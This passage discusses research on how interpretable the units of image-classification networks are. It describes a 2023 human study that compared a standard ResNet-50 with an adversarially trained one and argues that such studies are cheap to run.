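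The nearest case that tested prediction is Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 comparison of two ResNet-50s, one trained ordinarily and one trained adversarially to resist tiny changes designed to fool it. People predicted the adversarially trained network's units significantly better when the examples were synthetic visualisations. When the examples were photographs, which helped people more for every model tested, there was no practically relevant difference between the two networks. Adversarial training isn't meant to make units interpretable, but the result shows that whether one network seems more interpretable than another can depend on which examples people see.

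Cost is not a strong reason for the lack of such studies. Before their main experiment, the researchers calculated that they would need roughly 86 units per network to detect a difference of ten percentage points, and they settled on 84 units and 63 participants. At their pay rates, comparing two networks at that size would take 126 people and about $350, before fees and rejected answers. Adding a control with uninformative examples for each network would double both figures.
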